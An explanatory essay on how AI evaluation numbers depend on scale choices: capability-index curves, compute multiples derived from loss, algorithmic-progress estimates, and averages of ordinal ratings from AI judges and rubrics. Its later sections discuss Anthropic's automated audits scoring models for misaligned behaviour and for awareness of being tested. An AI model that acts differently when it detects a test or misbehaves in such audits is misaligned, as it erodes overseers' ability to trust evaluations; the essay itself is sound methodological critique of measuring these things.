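If the logistic curve correctly describes how scores depend on capability, only the zero and unit of the scale can be chosen freely, and comparing gaps is safe. But nobody has observed capability directly, so which gaps count as equal depends partly on the choice of curve.

Suppose three models score 50, 88 and 98 percent on a benchmark. On the logistic curve, the capability gap between the second and third models is 95 percent as large as the gap between the first and second. On the cumulative bell curve, which statisticians use for the same purpose, it is 75 percent as large. On the complementary log-log, an asymmetric S-shaped curve, it is 55 percent as large. All three curves put the models in the same order, and a handful of benchmark scores would seldom show which curve is correct.

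Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem affects AI evaluation in general. An estimate of ability depends on a theory of what ability is, and evaluators rarely state theirs. A plain average of correct answers treats every question as equally informative, but item response theory doesn't, so it can assign different abilities to two models that answer the same share of questions correctly but miss different ones. Jo and Wilson don't think any single theory is correct for all purposes, and they ask evaluators to document the one they use.

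The index also assumes that the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark, but real benchmarks deviate from it. A model that guesses at random on a test with four options averages 25 percent, while the curve falls towards zero. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90 percent, which on the curve corresponds to an ability moderately above the benchmark's difficulty.

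If each benchmark may have a rising curve of its own shape, the intervals disappear. Let f be a benchmark's curve, so that its score is f(C), and let g be any increasing function. Replace every capability C with g(C), and replace the curve f with a new curve that first undoes g and then applies f. The predicted score is then

f(g⁻¹(g(C))) = f(C)

which is what it was before. The data therefore fix only the order of the models. Statisticians have methods for this weaker assumption, such as Mokken scaling, which Jo and Wilson mention as an alternative, but the resulting scale is only ordinal.

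A rescaling of this kind can reverse which of two gains is larger. If capability doubled with every 5 ECI points, as time horizons roughly do, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1, GPT-5 would have 16 and Astra about 147. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra would then be almost nine times as large as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, whereas in ECI points it is four-fifths as large.

Keeping the logistic curve doesn't fully solve the problem, because each benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range. In the invented example below, the best model improves by 20 points a year. An easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has 170, and both have slopes of 0.2. The stretched scale doubles every distance above 140, which moves the hard benchmark's difficulty to 200 and halves its slope.

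| | Original scale | Stretched scale | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 120 | 120 | 50% | 0% |
| Year 2 | 140 | 140 | 98% | 0.2% |
| Year 3 | 160 | 180 | 100% | 12% |
| Year 4 | 180 | 220 | 100% | 88% |

On the stretched scale, progress is twice as fast after the second year. Yet the scores predicted by the two scales never differ by more than 0.04 percentage points. Only a benchmark that separates models on both sides of 140 could show which scale fits better. Epoch's data are more informative than this example because it has dozens of benchmarks with some overlap, but the typical model has been tested on fewer than half of them.

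### Benchmarks made for the models of the day

Designers want benchmarks that separate the models of current interest, so the tests change along with the models. This makes a change in the index's growth rate ambiguous. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, when developers were producing models especially good at such tasks. The index may have risen faster partly because its mix of tests shifted towards what the new models do best.

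The fitted slopes are consistent with this explanation. On average, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. But a steeper slope could also mean that a newer benchmark's tasks are more alike in difficulty, so this difference doesn't establish that the acceleration came from the tests.

Ho and colleagues identify a related weakness. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight in the index, which can change the capability scores even though every model's answers stay the same. The gaps between models therefore depend partly on how designers group questions into benchmarks.

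The index's scores also have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, counting up from the weakest model, and a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of the index. Ranks don't measure the size of an improvement, since a company could push its best model up a hundred places by releasing a hundred slightly different models. A smooth, believable chart is therefore little evidence that the index's intervals are right. The correlation isn't evidence that they are wrong, because any fairly evenly spread set of scores would correlate strongly with its ranks.

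### Epoch's checks

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a capability score has no obvious meaning and that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, but they argue that the simplest version works reasonably well. Its rankings broadly match what users of the models report. It accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. This is good evidence that models which do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, but weaker evidence that the scale has equal intervals, since an unevenly stretched scale can predict nearly the same scores.

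In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. The three were the index, METR's time horizon, and a set of mathematics benchmarks that the index already includes. Their agreement would be more convincing if they were more independent. METR also fits a logistic curve, and its tasks combine very short software actions with longer, more complex jobs, much as the index combines older benchmarks with newer ones. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of benchmarks couldn't have affected it.

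Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, so that an AI company is less likely to be able to raise its score by publishing only its best results. A company can still train a model to do well on the benchmarks that Epoch uses.

Even if the intervals are real, scores at the top of the scale are imprecise, because the logistic curve is nearly flat when a model solves almost everything. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a score of 50 percent implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4. The steepness of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score. The curve is therefore about a fifth as steep at 95 percent as at 50, so the same small error in the score produces about five times as large an error in the ECI.

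This problem recurs with frontier models. According to the notes on Anthropic's system card, most benchmarks in the company's internal index were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty in its score. In Epoch's September table, the interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for the record holder, Claude Fable 5, and 159.0 to 164.9 for the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro. Their scores differ by 0.8 points, which is too little to support a strong claim about progress.

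### Bayesian and four-skill versions

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the index. A Bayesian fit produces many sets of capabilities that are consistent with the data instead of one best set. An analyst can count how often one model is ahead of another across these sets. The two models' separate intervals don't show this, because errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty affect both models. Epoch says the new version has better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Those estimates still depend on an assumed curve shape, so they don't include the uncertainty about whether equal gaps on the index represent equal differences in capability.

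Other researchers refitted benchmark data in the summer of 2026 with human test-takers included, and found that one scale couldn't fit both people and AI models. Average people solve nearly all of some abstract puzzles that are hard for the models, but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions that the models answer well. Comparing the two on one scale can therefore get even their order wrong.

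They therefore estimated four separate abilities for each model and group of people: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version was much better at predicting scores left out of the fit. The leading models were ahead of every human group on the science scale, while human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. A gap fraction such as "halfway from an average person to an expert" would differ between the scales.

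Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one, and the researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. Without further assumptions, different runs of the analysis produced different abilities, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and the dates when models were forecast to overtake people shifted by months or years as a result. The assumption about new models also affects any growth rate calculated from the results, because when a new model has few scores, part of its measured progress comes from the assumption.

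## Language-model loss restated as a multiple of compute

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, language-model loss has a true zero. But no model can reach it, so "10 percent lower loss" is hard to interpret. AI researchers therefore often convert a fall in loss into a compute multiple, which is how many times more training compute an older method would need to match a newer one. Compute is a count of arithmetic operations, so one amount can be twice another. The conversion is the weak point, because it can turn the same small fall in loss into a multiple of 3 or of 35.

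### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gave probability p to the token that does come next, the surprise at that token is −ln p. Loss is the average surprise per token:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. One that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Loss has no maximum because the probability of the correct token can be arbitrarily close to zero.

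Many papers report perplexity, which is e^loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Percentage changes in loss and perplexity don't match. A 10 percent drop in loss lowers perplexity by 18 percent if loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, but by 33 percent if it falls from 4.0 to 3.6.

Part of the loss can never be removed, because a text can continue in more than one sensible way. The size of this floor is unknown, so researchers estimate it by training models of several sizes and extrapolating the curve of their losses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the floor at 1.9 for its own data and lists estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 in other studies. The estimates differ partly because some collections of text are more predictable than others, but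 two teams that analysed the same experiments still got 1.69 and 1.8. If a model's loss falls 10 percent, from 2.0 to 1.8, it has shed about 65 percent of its removable loss if the floor is 1.69, and all of it if the floor is 1.8.

Loss per token also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-letter passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.00, while another splits it into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 2.50. The second looks 25 percent worse, but the total surprise is 500 for both, so they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the length of the text removes the discrepancy. Computers store an ordinary English letter as one byte, and dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits:

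bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models score 500 / (1,000 × 0.693) = 0.72 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is only a partial remedy, because it still has a floor of unknown size and still depends on the text. A model trained on news articles will predict news better than an equally good model trained on computer code. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared models trained on different datasets by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

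### The conversion

As training compute C grows, the loss of a given method usually follows a curve close to

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the floor, and researchers fit A and α to the method's results. Each doubling of compute shrinks the removable part of the loss, L − E, by the same percentage, which is about 7 percent when α = 0.1.

Suppose the old method reaches a loss of L_old with compute C₀, and a new method reaches the lower loss L_new with the same compute. To match it, the old method would need some larger amount, C₁. The curve for the old method gives

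L_old − E = A × C₀^(−α)

L_new − E = A × C₁^(−α)

Dividing the first line by the second removes A:

(L_old − E) / (L_new − E) = (C₁ / C₀)^α

compute multiple = C₁ / C₀ = [(L_old − E) / (L_new − E)]^(1/α)

The table uses an α of 0.1, which makes the exponent 1/α equal to 10, so a small change in the removable loss corresponds to a large change in compute. The loss in the table falls from 2.00 to 1.97, a drop of 1.5 percent.

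| Floor E | Removable loss, old and new | Fall in removable loss | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 and 1.97 | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| 1.70 | 0.30 and 0.27 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 1.80 | 0.20 and 0.17 | 15% | 5.1 |
| 1.90 | 0.10 and 0.07 | 30% | 35 |
| 1.96 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 75% | about 1 million |
| 1.98 | 0.02 and none | – | does not exist |

The table somewhat overstates the problem because it changes the floor without changing α. In practice, researchers fit both to the same results. The steepness of the curve at a given loss is proportional to α × (L − E), so a higher floor goes with a higher α. If the old method's results near 2.00 fit a floor of 1.7 with an α of 0.1, they fit a floor of 1.9 about as well with an α of 0.3. The multiple for the higher floor is then 3.3 instead of 35, close to the 2.9 for the lower floor.

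But the two curves diverge at lower losses. For a new loss of 1.91, the first gives a compute multiple of 35 and the second gives about 2,200. The floor therefore matters most when the new method's loss is far below any the old method has reached. It mattered less for Gundlach and colleagues, whose small models had losses of 4 to 5, well above any plausible floor.

If someone has trained the old method with more compute, an evaluator can look up how much compute it needed to reach the new method's loss, without using a formula. The result is the same whether the scores are losses, perplexities or bits per byte, as with time lags between models. Patel and Han read their multiples off measured curves of benchmark scores in this way, though two of their comparisons required extrapolation.

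In the last row of the table, the new loss is below the old method's floor, so no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. A method may stop improving before it reaches the limit set by the text. For example, a model that sees only the previous two words will never predict as well as one that sees the whole page. If the old method has failed to match the new one with 1,000 times the compute, an evaluator can report a lower bound, such as "more than 1,000 times". The evaluator can also measure how much less compute the new method needs to match the old result, which may have an answer even when the original question has none.

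Even the multiple of 35 in the table corresponds to a loss only 1.5 percent lower, which users might not notice.

### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress the same way, usually as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text and found that the required compute halved about every 8 months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8) = 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

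In the December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 times a year from their fitted capability scores. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units when compute rose 2.718-fold. Among leading models, improvements other than compute added 0.297 units a year, so

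yearly factor = e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

The capability unit cancels, but the result is very sensitive to the denominator. The three Llama families separately gave factors of about 5, 4 and 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. It estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. For each of 12 score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median level gave a 16-fold reduction a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by judgement, gave 57, which is rounded up to 60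 in the title.

The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, and some levels had only two or three models. A plain average of the 12 factors would be about 2,500, almost entirely because of the highest one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew the claim after the weighted figure fell only to 44 without them and the median stayed at 16. The critic forecast a fall of about 13 times for the following year, not far from MIRI's expectation of 20. The median seems the safer summary, since no single level can move it much.

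Newer estimates still disagree. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, guesses a factor of 10 a year when later stages of training are included, but says his guess could easily change from day to day. Patel and Han found a factor of only 1.57 a year in controlled experiments, in which they trained small models with recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates into a factor of about 2.5, giving the most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it.

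| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 | Loss on two text collections, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Capability scores of leading models |
| MIRI | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training, including later stages |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | Small experiments, 2019–2025 |
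| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | Mostly the compute to run models |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know that the goal is achievable and can train small models on the outputs of large ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for modest capability levels fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, while improvements shared across the industry accounted for a factor of only 7.5. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Estimates can vary greatly depending on which companies and capability levels they cover.

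Estimates also differ in which improvements they include. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, whereas MIRI's includes later training that teaches models to reason. Reasoning models often use far more compute to answer a question, so a fall in training compute can overstate the fall in total compute. Better data also makes a large difference. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of data improvements contributed a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models and training recipes.

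The estimate is also uncertain because the 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the analysis could credit an improvement to the wrong cause. Ho accepts a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Recalculating with updated data widened the interval around the yearly factor of 3 to between 1.5 and 64.

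These differences matter for proposals to restrict AI by limiting training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold annual gains in training efficiency and warns that governments would have to keep lowering any limit as a result. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and the law allows 10^24. If efficiency triples each year, developers could reach the capability within the limit after about four years. If it grows 60-fold each year, they could do so in less than 14 months.

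### A multiple that grows with scale

In all these yearly factors, an improvement counts as the same multiple of compute whatever the size of the training run, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements are worth far more in large runs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, which it largely replaced after 2017. In their experiments, α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew.

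If the old method has the numbers A and α, and the new one has B and a larger exponent β, the two reach the same loss when

A × C_old^(−α) = B × C_new^(−β)

compute multiple = C_old / C_new = (A / B)^(1/α) × C_new^(β/α − 1)

When the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the multiple is constant. With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the multiple grows with the 0.39th power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.4 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues measured a multiple of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. They extrapolated a multiple of about 77 for the largest training runs of 2017. The claim that the Transformer is 29 times as efficient is therefore true only at a loss of 4.4.

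An improvement's compute multiple can also vary with scale when the exponent stays the same. In 2022, researchers corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but by about 7 at 10^23.

Together with smaller improvements, these two changes produce a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year, for training runs at the scale of 2023. For small training runs, the total is under 100 times. Some of the progress that seemed to come steadily from new ideas may therefore have come from two old ideas that yielded larger gains as companies spent more on compute. This would help explain a puzzle that Ho raises. The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look that different, but the models came out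 almost six years apart, which at 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter lowers the total from 3,360 to 485 or raises it to 35,860. The evidence that the multiple grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for its size in today's largest models.

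The choice of old method can determine whether the multiple grows at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The multiple grows by about 63 percent a year when these are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2 when they are compared with ordinary Transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the benefit of the design doesn't depend on scale. That assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that put the benefit at 7 times for 10^22 operations and 20 times for 10^20, and that found it growing with compute. It also cites evidence that filtering the training data helps small models but can hurt very large ones.

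Multiplying separate multiples doesn't reliably give the combined gain either. Gundlach and colleagues predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM from individual tests, but the actual gain was 7.9 times. Patel and Han's factors of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models multiply to 44, while their joint figure of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 over six years.

Forecasters nevertheless often use a single multiple. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The product is reasonable for a period in which all three rise together, but not for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the factor for algorithms would probably shrink too. Forethought similarly concludes that legal limits on training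 runs would stay effective for longer than a constant factor of 3 a year implies.

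## Ratings given by judges and rubrics

Language-model loss is calculated with a formula, but no formula can measure how badly a chatbot behaved in a conversation or how good a company's safety policy is, so evaluators ask a person or an AI model to read the material and pick a level from a list, often from 1 to 10. The numbers put the levels in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6. Percentages calculated from these ratings depend on how someone numbered the levels, and renumbering them without changing their order can sometimes change which of two averages is higher.

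### An automated judge's misbehaviour scores

Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit on its new Claude models. In simulated scenarios, an AI investigator plays the user and often invents the results of the model's actions. Another AI model, the judge, then scores each transcript out of 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic averaged the scores from about 4,100 investigations per model. It called Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but an improvement over Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

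Anthropic doesn't give a percentage for that regression, but people do report audit results as percentages. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model's awareness of being tested is about 30 percent higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6. Such a figure is sound if it compares shares of transcripts. If it compares average scores, it depends on which number the scale assigns to its lowest level, as in this invented example.

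| | Levels numbered 1 to 10 | Same levels numbered 0 to 9 | Same levels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's average | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| New model's average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Reduction | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The transcripts and the judge's opinions of them are the same in every column.

Evaluators do renumber levels in this way. Petri is an open-source audit tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, the judge scores each behaviour from 1 to 10, but Anthropic's published results run from 0 to 1. In one chart from the first release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.002 and the worst models up to 0.025, roughly twelve times as high. If 0 corresponds to level 1 and 1 to level 10, those averages are 1.02 and 1.23 on the judge's scale, and the worst model is only 20 percent higher.

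Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios reduced Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. If this figure comes from average scores, as the accompanying charts suggest, it has the same weakness. A fall from 0.200 to 0.105 on a 0-to-1 scale is about 47 percent, but on the 1-to-10 scale the same averages are 2.80 and 1.95, a fall of about 30 percent.

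Anthropic describes Petri's scores as "primarily meaningful in relative (rather than absolute) terms". The averages depend on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. The judge in Anthropic's own audit scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour, so even a conversation about personal finances gets a score for harmful sexual content.

Whether a ratio avoids this problem depends on the number assigned to the scale's lowest level. Suppose only a tenth of the scenarios could bring out a behaviour. Model A averages 6 on those scenarios and model B averages 3, and both score 1 on the rest.

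| | A | B | B is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant scenarios, lowest level = 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All scenarios, lowest level = 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Relevant scenarios, lowest level = 0 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| All scenarios, lowest level = 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |

If the lowest level is 0, irrelevant scenarios shrink both averages by the same factor, which cancels from the ratio. This is a good reason to number the levels from 0. But the 60 percent figure still depends on the steps between levels being equal.

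### When the order of two averages flips

As on any ordinal scale, renumbering the levels can reverse the order of two averages. If one model's three transcripts score 1, 1 and 5 and another's score 2, 2 and 2, the first model looks worse because its average is higher, at 2.33 to 2. If the five lowest levels are numbered 1, 4, 4.3, 4.6 and 5 instead, the second model looks worse, with an average of 4 to the first's 2.33.

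Comparing these averages means deciding how much worse a level 5 is than a level 2. The first model is worse only if the step from level 1 to level 5 is more than three times the step from level 1 to level 2. Someone who worries about rare disasters would say it is far more than three times. Someone who worries about everyday annoyances might disagree, and the judge's scores can't show who is right.

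An average also combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly. *Automated Behavioral Audit* puts Mythos Preview's average for misaligned behaviour at about 1.4 on a 1-to-10 scale. A model would get that average if 40 percent of its transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored 1. It would also get that average if about 4 percent scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would be far more alarming.

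In July 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the audit. This claim is much safer than a percentage because it is only about order, and Opus 5 beat earlier models on a variety of measures. Agreement between the measures still can't rule out that the order would reverse if the rating levels were numbered differently, because the measures all use the same numbering.

### Points for safety policies

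A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. Unlike most scores in the earlier sections, a rubric's total has a maximum, so "34 percent of the points" is well defined. But the people who write the rubric decide what earns points and how many.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used a rubric to grade the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from an organisation called SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and combined the 780 scores with a set of weights. In outline,

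total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + w₆₅s₆₅

where each s is a score from 0 to 100 percent and the weights w add up to 1.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. This was 51 percent, "almost triple the median".

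| Part of the rubric | Peer ceiling | Median | Ceiling divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 2.6 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 2.9 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Whole rubric | 51% | 18% | 2.8 |

The four ceilings average 51 percent, which gives each part a quarter of the weight. If governance carried 70 percent of the weight and the other parts 10 percent each, the ceiling would be 65 percent and a company with the median score in every part would have 19 percent, a ratio of 3.4. If risk analysis carried the 70 percent instead, the ceiling would be 37 percent and the same company would have 18 percent, a ratio of 2.1. "Almost triple" therefore depends partly on a judgment about how much governance should count.

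The choice of criteria also affects these figures. If Stelling and colleagues had given half the weight to new criteria that every company fully meets, the ceiling would rise to 75.5 percent and the median to 59 percent, and "almost triple" would become "28 percent higher". Giving that weight to criteria that no company meets would instead halve both original figures and leave their ratio unchanged. Harm rates change in the same way when a tester adds prompts that every model answers or every model refuses.

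Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. The imaginary company does at least as well as every real company on every criterion, so no set of weights could put it behind any of them. For the company with median scores in all four parts, the ratio stays between 1.6 and 3.8 however those parts are weighted, because the ratio of two weighted totals always falls within the range of the ratios for the parts. So the median company could earn many more points by copying practices that its rivals already have. Stelling and colleagues reasonably use the ceiling mainly to argue this.

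The ceiling may be a little too high, though. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and taking the best of twelve scores on each of 65 criteria favours scores that were too generous. Publishing the best of many private tests on Arena favours lucky results in a similar way. Some of the practices might also be hard to combine in one company.

A company that scores three times as many points as another is also not necessarily three times as safe. The rubric gives points for making a commitment rather than for the commitment's quality, and a company may not do what its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues publish the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

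### The dispute over search-engine scores

Almost everyone who works with ratings averages them anyway. Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued in unusual detail about whether this does harm in practice. In a typical test, people mark which documents are relevant to each query. A formula then turns each engine's ranked results into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the researchers average the scores over the queries.

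One such formula, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. An engine scores 1 if the top result is relevant, 0.5 if the first relevant result is second, and 0.33 if it is third. Dropping from first to second place lowers the score three times as much as dropping from second to third.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that reciprocal rank and other popular measures are not interval scales, so researchers shouldn't average them or use statistical tests that assume equal intervals. ("IR" stands for information retrieval, the study of search.) They propose replacing each score with its place in the ordered list of possible scores, so that every step has the same size. For a list of five results, the conversion is:

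| First relevant result | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Converted score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The conversion can reverse a comparison. Suppose engine A puts the first relevant document at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another, while engine B puts it at rank 2 both times. A has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.625 to 0.5, but B has the higher converted score, 4 to 3.5.

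Ferrante and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying seven common measures to several collections from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running American series of search evaluations. Converting the scores substantially changed the order of the averages for all seven measures. It also changed, on average, about 25 percent of the decisions about which engines differed significantly. Some differences lost their significance and others gained it, and the size of the effect varied greatly between statistical tests.

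Converting the scores doesn't solve every problem with averaging. Recall, another of the seven measures, is the share of all relevant documents that an engine finds. Finding one more relevant document raises recall by 50 percentage points for a query with two relevant documents, but by only 1 point for a query with a hundred. Ferrante and colleagues cite these differences between queries as a separate reason to be careful with averages.

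Moffat, another search researcher, objected in a published comment. Ferrante and colleagues quote his main arguments in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022). Moffat holds that an interval scale doesn't need evenly spaced values, as long as the gaps between scores match the gaps in what they measure. Here, that is how useful a page of results is to a certain group of users. If reciprocal rank matches usefulness for those users, it is already an interval scale, and spacing the values evenly would distort it. If it doesn't match, even spacing is unlikely to help. He therefore thinks the case against a measure should rest on evidence about users, not on its uneven gaps.

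In their reply, Ferrante and colleagues say that Moffat misunderstands what an interval scale is. They cite the formal condition that when one gap is larger than another, some object must mark off the smaller gap inside the larger one. Reciprocal rank fails this condition. The gap from 1 to 0.5 is larger than the gap from 0.5 to 0.33, so some page of results would have to score 0.83, and none can. They also say that Moffat overlooks the overall goal, which is to draw conclusions that stay true under every permissible transformation and are more likely to hold beyond one experiment. They accept that there may be better ways to achieve this than theirs.

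Moffat seems right that uneven spacing is not in itself a defect. A thermometer that could show only 0, 10, 15 and 40 degrees would still measure differences correctly, because physicists have established the size of a degree by other means. But the condition that Ferrante and colleagues cite does point to a real difficulty, because when the possible scores are few and uneven, comparing them with one another can't show that the gaps are the right size. That evidence has to come from outside the scores, and Moffat's argument depends on having it.

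That evidence would have to settle which of the two versions of engine A's and B's scores to use. A user who reads down the list and stops at the first relevant document reads five documents in total with A and four with B. The converted score effectively counts these documents. Reciprocal rank gives the number of relevant documents per document read, and its average is higher for A. The choice is like the one between average time and average speed, and depends on what the users care about.

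The 25 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of earlier conclusions were wrong. Ferrante and colleagues say they don't know whether decades of search research produced questionable results. Their experiment compares two ways of spacing the same scores and doesn't test which better reflects what users experience. But it is strong evidence that spacing matters in practice, and a researcher who averages scores without justification relies on an assumption that can change the result.

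Moffat's defence is harder to apply to an AI judge's ratings. For reciprocal rank, a simple account of how a user behaves explains the gaps between scores. To defend an average misbehaviour score in the same way, an evaluator would have to justify the trade-offs that the numbering implies, for example that ten transcripts rated one level above the minimum are together as bad as one rated ten levels above it.

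### Reports that survive renumbering

The simplest alternative to an average is the share of cases at or above a described level. Anthropic reports results this way in part of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during audit transcripts, and a judge scores the evidence that the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 1 means there is no evidence, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or unconnected to what the model does, and 6 or higher means it is connected to a concrete choice.

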